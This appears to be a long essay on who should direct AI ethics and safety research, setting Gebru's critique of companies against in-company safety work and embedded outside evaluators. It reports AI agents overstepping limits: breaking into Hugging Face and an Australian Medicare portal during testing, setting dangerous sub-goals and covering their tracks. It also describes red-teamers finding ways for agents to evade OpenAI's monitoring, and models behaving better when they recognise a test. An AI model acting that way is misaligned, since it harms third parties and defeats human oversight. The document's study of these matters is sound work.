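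Musk was ranking dangers by their worst possible outcome. On that ranking, even a small chance of extinction can outweigh a great deal of certain suffering. Gebru could reply that we should discount harms nobody can study yet, or that justice requires us to put people who are already suffering first. But she mostly replies that the danger is imaginary. "Magical machine gods don't exist," she told Duran. This reply makes the case for starting with present harms depend heavily on how capable AI systems are, or soon will be.

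### Who causes the harm and who profits

In 2023, Gebru compared AI to a gold rush in which "the people making money are not the ones in the midst of it" (Pringle, 2023, *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a 'gold rush'*). The 2023 reply likewise describes the race to build larger systems as "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". If companies chose to race, they could have chosen otherwise, and it is fair to hold them responsible for the results.

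An incident in July 2026 tested this way of assigning blame. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting company where Mitchell was working when she co-wrote the reply. In Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times*, Anirudh Dinesh calls the incident "a chain of poor human decisions". He objects to the way many people described it as AI going rogue, and wants people to treat AI as engineering rather than mythology.

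Dinesh's point about responsibility holds however intelligent the agents were. People at OpenAI decided what to run, how to isolate it and who would watch it, and they would be answerable for those decisions even if the agents did something nobody expected. But we can know whom to blame without knowing how to stop the next break-in, which may take technical research into why the agents behaved as they did.

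Companies also aren't the only ones who cause harm. Danish public hospitals used the faulty surgical model, and governments buy the border systems and weapons that critics complain about. So moving the agenda from companies to governments wouldn't remove the conflict of interest. Gebru seems to agree, at least about armies. In *Timnit Gebru*, a 2026 interview in Scientific American, she says research incentives should be independent of "corporations or the military".

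### Why a company's choice of problems is suspect

Google's treatment of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper is the best-known evidence that companies cannot be trusted to set the agenda, but the incentive behind it applies to other companies too. A company that looks for harm in its own product may produce evidence for its critics and for people who want to sue it. If it never looks, it can truthfully say that it knows of no problem.

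Gebru wants to reverse this incentive. She told O'Brien of the Associated Press that drug companies would be "punished for not looking", and she thinks technology companies should face the same standard. She also told MIT Sloan that an independent institute can pursue work that a company doesn't expect to profit from, including research into "fundamental flaws" in the technology the company uses.

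"Cannot be trusted" is still too strong if it means that company researchers never study the right things. Gebru's own team at Google invented Model Cards and got the gendered pronouns out of Gmail's suggested replies. A company has good commercial reasons to fix problems that annoy its customers, but much less reason to study harm to other people, such as the workers who filter a chatbot's worst outputs, particularly if the remedy would raise costs or mean withdrawing a product. These incentives support the narrower claim that companies will predictably neglect some harms and so shouldn't have the only say.

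Companies may also influence AI ethics itself. When IBM's face-recognition system turned out to work badly on women with darker skin, the company built a larger and more varied set of photographs called Diversity in Faces, which still sorted people into two genders and several races. IBM treated the problem as one of accuracy, which engineers can improve, and did not address whether software should classify people this way at all.

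Researchers who take no company money can end up with the same narrow questions. In 2019 two Danish foundations, Villum and Velux, offered 100 million kroner for research on a more democratic data-based society. The money did not come from a technology company, but much research of this kind deals with problems that technology companies created. Such work can be worthwhile, though the worry is that a field might do nothing else. The 2018 face-analysis study, for example, measured accuracy and prompted responses from IBM and Microsoft.

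### What would change in funding, venues and method

Gebru told Scientific American that "the funding needs to come from a different place." If scholars rule out both corporate and military money, that leaves civilian research agencies, charitable foundations and small donors. None of these is neutral. Open Philanthropy, the Center for AI Safety's main known funder in 2022 and 2023, has firm views about which risks matter. Gebru would probably say this supports her argument, since she told Duran that the billionaires who pay for the field are the same people who fear extinction. But it also means that scholars need to be independent of their other funders as well as companies, and should say who pays them.

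One proposal is to move AI ethics out of computer science departments and limit company sponsorship to purely technical work. This would protect ethicists from sponsors, but it would also separate them from the engineers who would have to act on their findings. Another option is to work with trade unions, as Scandinavian researchers did decades ago when computers were arriving in workplaces. They worked with local unions on how the new systems affected workers, and tried to get the results into laws and labour agreements. The unions were a source of research questions as well as an audience for the answers.

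DAIR takes a similar approach. According to Fortune (2022), its research starts from the perspective of the places and people AI is most likely to harm, and TIME describes its work as a mix of research and community building. In TIME's *Timnit Gebru on Not Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI* (2022), Gebru says she wants people harmed by technology to "imagine the future that they want".

A researcher at a company that sells software for ranking job applicants would probably ask whether it ranks men and women equally accurately. Rejected applicants might want to know why they can't see their scores, and a union might ask whether the employer should be using the software at all. The last two questions don't come up if the research starts from the model.

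However, starting from affected people has a serious limitation, because it finds only harms that already have victims. Nobody can speak from experience about a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Affected people also disagree with one another, and someone has to decide which of them to invite to meetings.

Gebru's favourite example of research on a small budget is Te Hiku Media, a New Zealand company that makes tools for reviving languages. It built its own cluster, a small data centre, instead of renting computers from Google or Amazon. She told Scientific American that "constraints breed innovation". Te Hiku shows that a small organisation can build something useful to its own community. It is also a company, so Gebru can't be objecting to commerce as such. But researchers can't use a small cluster to find out what the largest models can do.

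### Are the systems oversold?

Gebru's most contestable claim is about what AI can do. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, broadcast by Democracy Now! on 1 October 2026, she calls AI products "faulty, unreliable systems" that their makers market as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent". Bender similarly told the BBC in May that the companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

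Calling language models unreliable is fair. A model that lacks a fact will often make something up when it could have said that it didn't know, and users can't easily tell when this happens.

The claim that AI is oversold holds up less well. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that month. The model could not have remembered the disproof from its training data, because the conjecture had been unresolved for eighty years. That makes this result different from the tests Gebru rightly criticizes, in which researchers sometimes test models on their own training data and a model can score well by remembering the answers.

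The break-in at Hugging Face took a different kind of skill. Both it and the Erdős result came before Gebru's autumn interviews, and they make "unsubstantiated" hard to defend as a description of the models' abilities in mathematics and hacking. Gebru is right that nobody has built a god, but concern about loss of control doesn't require the models to be all-knowing. Wright (2026), in *Traditional Safety Measures are 'Unraveling' as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns*, reports that a United Nations scientific panel concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that agents with a seemingly harmless task can set themselves dangerous sub-goals, organise into hierarchies and try to cover their tracks.

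An AI model can be both highly capable and faulty. The same model can break into a network and invent a historical date. Unreliability is mostly a nuisance to the people who trust a system if the system can do very little, but it becomes a danger to people who have never used the system if it can break into companies.

### What survives if the systems are highly capable

Most of the argument still holds as AI models become more capable. A content moderator's wages and trauma don't depend on whether the model can prove theorems, and neither does an artist's complaint that a company took her work without paying. The companies' conflict of interest probably gets worse, because a company with a more capable product has more money and power to lose from bad news about it. If anything, the case for outside scrutiny is stronger for a system that can attack computer networks than for one that can't.

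Future dangers can't be dismissed as imaginary, so the case for always putting present harms first fails too. Someone could still defend that order on grounds of justice, or because present harms are easier to study, but they would have to weigh those reasons against a danger that a United Nations panel now takes seriously.

Some harms that used to be seen as future risks have also now happened. The break-in at Hugging Face had an identifiable victim, so a researcher who starts from present harms would have to include it in 2026. That researcher would soon be asking how to monitor and contain AI agents, which is a standard question in AI safety.

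High capability makes one part of the programme harder to carry out. To find out the worst that a closed model can do, a researcher may need to test it with its safeguards off, which an outsider can't do without the company's help. Independent scholars can choose their own questions but may still need a company's permission to answer them. Small budgets and community ties don't solve this problem, though a law requiring access might.

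### Distrust of the executives without disbelief in the danger

Gebru regards the companies' warnings as a bid for control. She told Duran that the coded message is that "the vanguards of humanity" will bring utopia if they control AI, and that anyone else will bring an apocalypse. She connected the warnings to OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public and hopes for defence contracts. She also said the companies were now using the danger as an excuse not to sell shares. Both could be true at different times, but her explanation is difficult to test because it accounts equally well for selling shares and not selling them.

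On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading technology executives signed a set of voluntary safety standards (Goodman, 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*). Two days later, Gebru said that the executives were lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, meaning that industry influence on policymakers has produced a result that harms the public. Voluntary standards do suit companies better than binding ones, but whether these standards harmed the public depends on what would have happened without them.

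Other critics share her distrust but draw a different conclusion. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that campaigns against AI in surveillance and warfare, published *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) on 14 September, after heads of frontier companies had called for a pause. The group's director, Evan Greer, said, "We can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say," but added that the technology was dangerous anyway, and that unregulated AI threatened human rights and liberty, "if not humanity itself".

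Greer's position is easier to defend than Gebru's because it doesn't assume a warning is false because of the speaker's motives. An executive may exaggerate a danger for profit, and the danger may still be real. Lawmakers can find out by asking someone else, and Greer wants them to listen to independent experts, civil society and the communities most affected. She also asked for rules that don't undermine open-source models or entrench the largest companies. This part is harder, since the strictest controls on dangerous models would probably apply to open ones too.

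Writers in the left-wing press had the same disagreement that day. Lennard wrote in *The Intercept* that the choice between apocalypse and redemption was a distraction. Futrelle (2026), in *The Nation* article *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of AI hype, stands somewhere between them. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he rejects former Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon's warning that humanity might not be here in five years, but defends Coxon against personal attacks. He accepts that AI is already doing harm and that "many real risks" lie ahead. Marcus also thinks the constant talk of extinction has made things worse, which is close to Gebru's view.

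### Turning justice into engineering work

Engineers have a practical objection to this agenda. They can work on reducing the error rate for darker-skinned women, but they don't know what to build when the goal is to challenge concentrated power. Even fairness, which sounds more technical, can be defined in several conflicting ways.

Suppose a bank uses software to flag loan applicants who will default. It has 100 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 50 will default, and in group B, 20 will. In both groups, the software flags 80 percent of the people who will default and wrongly flags 20 percent of those who would repay.

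| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 16 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 50% |

The error rates are equal, but a flag is right four times out of five in group A and only half the time in group B. An engineer could adjust the software to make flags equally reliable, but then the error rates would differ. If the groups default at different rates, and the software catches some defaulters but wrongly flags some other people, no adjustment can equalise both the error rates and the reliability of flags.

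So engineers do need someone to tell them which kind of fairness to aim for. The example also supports the critics, because engineering cannot settle who should bear the harm from mistakes, and the bank has an interest in the answer. Applicants might also object that group B's lower default rate is irrelevant if neither group can appeal.

Many of the remedies that Gebru and her allies want are legal and institutional, such as the disclosure and accountability rules in the 2023 reply. Her comparison with drug companies also implies a duty to look for harm before selling a product. A legislature can impose these duties without anyone first working out how to express justice in code.

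Applying the law still requires technical expertise. A duty to look for harm means little until someone specifies which tests count, and a court can't judge whether a company took reasonable care with an AI agent unless experts know what reasonable care would involve. Liability works best when a harm leaves a victim who can sue and a company that can pay, so it is a poor remedy for the worst outcomes that safety researchers fear.

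Gebru told MIT Sloan that she doesn't argue against researchers working for big technology companies. She wants the law to protect them, including through stronger whistleblower protection and better use of anti-discrimination law. This would help an ethics researcher whose managers had blocked a paper, as well as a safety researcher who found that a model was more dangerous than the company had admitted.

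## The case for doing safety research inside the companies that build the models

Gebru wants the law to protect researchers who work for big technology companies. Those who argue for working there go further and say that some research on preventing harm can't happen anywhere else. The companies have the strongest models, often months before the public does, and the computing power to train and test them. They also have records of how customers use their products, and they can change a product or stop training it. On this view, an outside researcher studies a weaker system and publishes after the company has made the important decisions.

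Anthropic's own statements support at least the part about access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a gap between what a company understands about its systems and what outside evaluators understand, and says Anthropic wants to close it. Anthropic also says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. So even by the company's account, a researcher who relies on public information lacks some information that matters for safety work.

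### What only insiders have

Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the Hugging Face break-in supports the complaint that outside testers get access too late. Until recently, outside testers often received only the final checkpoint, the last saved copy of a model before its release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face much earlier in development, so no test of a finished model could have caught them.

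Apollo also has broader reasons for doing safety research inside the companies. Employees use a model long before customers do, and a misaligned model could tamper with its successor during that time. Some dangers depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every use. A model may also recognise a test and behave better because of it.

Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-like access to a company's models and systems under agreed terms. It therefore had an interest in making this argument, though the point about timing is sound. OpenAI had already given some outsiders early checkpoints, starting with GPT-4. For GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of deception, hacking, laboratory planning and long stretches of unsupervised work. But a tester with an early checkpoint sees only the model and learns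 little about how the company uses it.

Outside researchers have to study weaker systems when a company's strongest models are unreleased, but much other research doesn't have this limit. Buolamwini and Gebru, for example, tested face-analysis software that IBM and other companies were already selling, which didn't require inside access. Computing power is also a weaker reason to do the research inside companies than it seems, because companies can lend it to outsiders, as OpenAI and Anthropic now do for some of their evaluators.

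Usage data is harder to replace. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) list what only the companies can see: logs of how models respond to different people, reports of safety incidents, the data and methods used to adjust a model after its main training, and the results of internal tests. They argue that outsiders can hardly check a company's safety claims without this information.

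Researchers want this kind of evidence. Bo and colleagues asked respondents how often they ran studies with people and how much they would value doing so. In every field, respondents valued such studies more than their current practice reflected, and they were keener on field studies, which observe people in ordinary settings, than on laboratory ones. A governance researcher at a university told them, "we have such little evidence on the effects on people."

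Evidence about how people use AI models is expensive to collect from outside the companies that build them. One of the 17 researchers whom Bo and colleagues interviewed had to drop a $300,000 study of people working with AI after losing a grant. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Recruiting participants also takes time, and companies update their models so often that the version studied may be out of date by the time the study ends. The companies already have records of millions of people using the current version.

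Several interviewees doubted that companies should be the ones to study those records. A policy manager at a non-profit said companies have "business incentives" to make their models look robust, and worried that people trust the results because the companies employ the best scientists. Companies and non-profits also often have no equivalent of the formal ethics review that universities require for research on people. Two interviewees brought up Facebook's emotional contagion study of 2014, in which the company altered what users saw to test whether moods spread online.

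Most of these views about companies came from academics. About 71 percent of the survey's respondents worked in universities, and only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry. The industry interviewee was as critical as anyone, complaining of an "obsession with a single metric" in the tests the field uses to measure progress. Another interviewee thought the prejudice was mutual, with some AI safety researchers assuming that traditional academia produces little good work.

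Bo and colleagues also found that technical researchers rated studies with human participants as less useful than sociotechnical researchers did, and worked with other disciplines less often. If companies hire mostly technical researchers, the people with the most access to usage data may be the least inclined to use it to learn about users.

The power to change a product is the one advantage that a company can't share with outside researchers. Gebru's team had some of this power at Google, where it got Gmail's suggested replies changed. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Cotra (2026) connects the slowdowns to that year's incidents of misaligned models in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Outsiders could have recommended the slowdowns,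 but only the companies or a government order could have made them happen.

### Can insiders steer?

Access to a company's managers is useful to a researcher only if they listen, and in the autumn of 2026 some did. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that a small group of elite researchers had great influence over OpenAI and other companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees said they had helped to move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California on independent auditing.

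The researchers have leverage because few people can push a frontier model forward. During the hiring contest of 2025, the most sought-after received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation if they want to keep such people. A source close to the Trump administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, which suggests they have some influence there, although a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

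Whether the researchers caused the changes is less certain. OpenAI told Axios that its policy positions follow from what it sees in its own technology. Curi's sources also pointed to a political backlash and closer scrutiny after the year's safety incidents, either of which could have led the executives to change course without pressure from staff. Employees who say they changed the company's positions may be right, but they are judging their own influence.

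More than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed the "pacing the frontier" petition, which called for slower AI development. Hardly anyone at those companies had signed the pause letter in 2023, so calls to slow down no longer come only from outsiders. Such a call had also become safer to make. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September 2026, so an Anthropic employee who signed the similarly named petition was hardly defying him.

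OpenAI fired three employees on 1 October, the day before the Axios article appeared. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information and breaking the "deep level of trust" needed to keep systems safe. Curi took the firings as a sign that OpenAI would tolerate only limited dissent, but they may simply have been a response to a leak. Google gave a similar reason for dismissing Mitchell in 2021, and in both cases colleagues had to guess whether the company was protecting its secrets or punishing critics. Employees who think it was punishing critics will be more careful about speaking up, even if they are wrong.

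Other insiders gave up trying to influence their companies from within and left. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Several of his colleagues publicly endorsed his concerns while still working there, which would be rare in most industries. According to the Center for AI Safety's September newsletter, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he judged current models low-risk.

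By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. Digital Market Reports, in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), quoted him calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. Robinson's departure is the more worrying of the two for anyone who relies on company research, because outsiders learn about OpenAI's safety work largely through reports like his.

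Two well-placed employees, who had access to far more information than the public, resigned after concluding that staying wasn't enough. We can't infer from two resignations how often insiders fail, because the most disappointed people are the ones who leave. On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies.

The comparison with Google in 2020 suggests that companies listen most to the employees they need to build their models. Many Google employees protested Gebru's treatment, but she didn't get her job back. The researchers who worried OpenAI's executives in 2026 had influence because the company needed them to build its next model, and they used that influence mainly on the speed of AI development and on regulation. An employee who studies bias or working conditions lacks this leverage, unless colleagues who build the models use theirs on that employee's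 behalf.

### What 161 studies of industry practice found

Most people who work on preventing harm at technology companies are not star scientists. Companies usually call this work "responsible AI". It covers fairness, transparency, privacy, accountability and safety in products, and much of it would count as AI ethics. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published from 2019 to August 2025, that gathered evidence from people working in industry.

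Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed. Any resulting bias would probably favor the companies.

Studies of company practice report progress. In the early studies, fairness testing usually depended on a motivated individual, and some employees found biases by chance. Some companies told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" rather than look for problems. Since 2023, more employees have described regular in-house tests and specialised jobs. A few companies count good documentation towards performance targets.

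The main finding, though, is that companies often give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention this, and a similar number found that even the staff assigned to the work often lack the necessary expertise or training. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what each one meant, which is a poor way to choose between measures that can't all be satisfied at once.

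Microsoft's presence among the authors doesn't easily explain findings like these. It may matter more for their advice that governments should prefer rules companies can implement, and real accountability, over compliance with procedures. That advice could be excellent, but a company would have reasons to like it even if it weren't.

In the review, 106 papers used interviews, while only three used close observation of people at work and two used controlled experiments. Employees who agree to talk about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do. The review therefore provides much better evidence about what these employees experience than about whether their work reduced harm.

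Practitioners ranked privacy first in all four surveys that compared their concerns, which Deng and colleagues connect to existing privacy laws. European employees often said they had learned about these issues through European Union regulation. So lawmakers had already influenced what company staff worried about.

Employees and the public don't always want the same things either. In one of the reviewed studies, a representative sample of Americans put more weight on transparency, accountability and privacy than practitioners did, while practitioners were more willing to put fairness ahead of a system's performance. Companies now consult users more than they used to, but generally after settling a product's core features, when users can still report faults but it's too late to ask for a different product.

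Some teams have also started to improve pay and offer mental-health support for the outside workers who label their data. Gebru and her colleagues accused the industry of ignoring harm to these workers, among other harms. A company is unusually well placed to fix this because it signs the contracts.

### Do insiders tell the public what they find?

Safety research inside a company benefits the rest of the world only if the results become public. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). No outsider could have compiled that list, and the company deserves some credit for publishing it. Most of the cases dated from May or June, which suggests that OpenAI took months to disclose at least some of them. Readers also can't tell how many cases OpenAI left out.

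In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Either OpenAI knew in June and did not tell the government whose data was involved, or it found out later and its monitoring was too slow to provide an early warning.

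In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reported gaps in the monitoring in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had deep access to the system and spent three weeks trying to defeat it. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when the testing began. OpenAI says it now monitors every such run for its most capable models.

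Both sides can cite this example. Outsiders noticed what OpenAI had missed, which supports the critics. But they could do so only because OpenAI gave them access, and only OpenAI could fix what they found.

The companies' published claims about risk have needed outside correction too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report in May and agreed with the conclusion, but thought the evidence was inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, which had a small sample, and had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results. METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

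A later case involved the wording of an Anthropic report from August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with a private one that METR could read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was accurate on Anthropic's best estimate, but it would have given readers the wrong idea of how close the figure was to two.

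### Do outsiders lack access only because companies withhold it?

Critics can accept that insiders see more and still reject the conclusion that safety research should be left to the companies. Outsiders study weaker models and start later because companies keep the stronger models to themselves and are slow to invite outsiders in. If the companies created this lack of access, they can't reasonably use it to argue that they should do the research themselves.

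This objection is mostly right about models and data. Two programmes that began in 2026 show that a frontier company can give outsiders access when it wants to. But companies have some good reasons to limit access. Model details could help a competitor or a criminal, and chat logs contain things that users would not tell a stranger. How much access remains after a company takes precautions against these risks depends on the terms.

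Anthropic moved first. In his September essay, quoted at length in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), Amodei committed the company to giving embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. He compared them to supervisors who work inside banks. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started. They use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) stressed in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto what they publish.

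On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access too, but the programme that followed was more modest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how models behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

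The main terms compare as follows.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of questions | Anthropic described a broad role: commitments, incidents, training | Each assessor has an agreed scope; METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
| Talking to employees | About fifteen interviews for METR's November report | Apollo can talk to pre-approved staff, but needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to publish what they say |
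| What the company can remove | In the November report, any non-public information | Confidential information; Transluce also can't publish results on internal-only models |
| What evaluators can say about removals | That they happened, and whether findings depended on them | How they affected the conclusions |
| Money | No payment; free use of models | No payment to Transluce; OpenAI covers its computing costs |

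#### Who picks the questions

In OpenAI's programme, OpenAI and the assessor it has chosen largely decide what to study. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside the company for four months on whether models try to subvert the controls on them. They will look at whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Its staff can ask for more access during the assessment, and Transluce promises in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to publish which requests OpenAI refused.

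These questions are important, and all of them belong to AI safety. None of the four assessors has the job of studying how OpenAI's products affect workers, or whether the products treat some users worse than others. OpenAI said the first assessments would concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. A company that chooses its outside assessors and their purpose is still setting the agenda, even if it doesn't interfere with their findings.

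Goodfire's role is even further from independent scrutiny. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked a lot like contract work, though he was glad OpenAI was getting the help.

Limited access to employees also restricts what evaluators can ask. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees, she said, "tell you what you're missing." If someone who isn't on Apollo's approved list gets in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, which might deter worried employees from making contact.

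OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. But Transluce called its own arrangement "not comparable" to employee-level access.

#### What the company can remove or delay

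Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's first large study under close access at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there, examining internal figures on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR's redacted report concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

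Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so they have to take its verdict partly on trust. The assessment states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a serious reason, especially for people who think AI development is already too fast. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing.

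Under OpenAI's terms, Transluce will work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about that model. This restriction matters to the case for inside access because outsiders have no other way to study unreleased models. The full, unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people above the managers will see them.

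Apollo's terms are better on one point. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI can also request delays to publication. A delay is clearly justified when a report describes an unfixed security flaw, but much less so when it describes a broken promise.

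#### Who pays, and who can end it

METR took no money from Anthropic for its November study, only free use of models, mostly for analysing data. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI either. Declining payment removes one obvious conflict of interest, but it means the evaluators need other funders. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers feeling safe.

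Evaluators can also be too close to a company without taking its money. Gyges argues that METR isn't independent enough and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some company staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

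The hardest criticism to answer is that METR lacks authority. Bank supervisors have legal powers, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation, so Amodei overstates the similarity between them. The criticism of METR's independence is weaker, because METR has since said publicly that most of its best evidence had disappeared from the report, which an evaluator afraid of its host would not have done.

Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, doubts that the field is ready for auditing. An auditor checks a company's claims against a standard, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it's hard to know whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. She wants the evidence itself to be public so that the wider field can argue about it and work out what the standards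 should be. Other scientists can't repeat an evaluator's private judgement, however honest it is. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, a point EconoTimes repeated.

### Access without an invitation

These programmes depend on the goodwill of the companies, so some researchers want legal rules for access. Strauss and colleagues, whose work is supported by three charitable foundations, propose giving outside researchers structured access to data from AI systems in use. This would include logs of what a system did, and possibly the data used to train and adjust it. They argue that this access is becoming practical because businesses that build on AI models already use standard monitoring tools, and researchers could connect to similar ones.

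Companies have a reason to refuse access to their logs, which might end up as evidence in a lawsuit. Strauss and colleagues therefore think that access will probably require liability safe harbours, meaning legal protection for specified conduct. Without them, research on deployed systems would have to rely on partnerships between companies and public bodies. A narrow law could stop people from using a company's data sharing against it while leaving it fully liable for any harm its product did, but a broader exemption would let a company escape a lawsuit by handing its records to a university.

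Outside testers also need protection. To find out whether a chatbot will help with a crime, a tester has to ask it to, which may break the company's terms of use. The company could then close the tester's account or threaten to sue. A safe harbour could protect people who test in good faith, leave other users' data alone and give the company time to fix what they find. Someone other than the company being tested should decide what counts as good faith.

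Legal protection wouldn't solve the problem of privacy. Anthropic's Clio tool analyses patterns across conversations while protecting the people in them, and outsiders could use something similar without reading anybody's chats. Strauss and colleagues point out that Clio covers only people who use Anthropic's own app. It misses products that businesses build on Anthropic's models through an API, which may lack the app's safeguards. Bo and colleagues suggest that non-profits could arrange access to company data for academics, whose universities would provide the ethics review.

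Rules of this kind would probably most help the researchers left out of the embedded programmes. A researcher studying whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to some patients than to others needs records of real conversations, and working alongside the people training the next model wouldn't provide them.

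## Independent scientists who fear catastrophe and distrust the companies

Better access for outsiders would still leave each company to decide what it builds and when it stops. Some of the people most afraid of catastrophe want to take those decisions away from the companies. They agree with Dario Amodei and Sam Altman that AI could escape human control, but they don't think either man should be in charge of preventing it.

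The best-known members of this group are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's models. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn the public full-time. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes him putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at "between 10% and 50%". Bengio has spent his career at the University of Montreal. LeCun, who runs his own AI company, doesn't share their worry.

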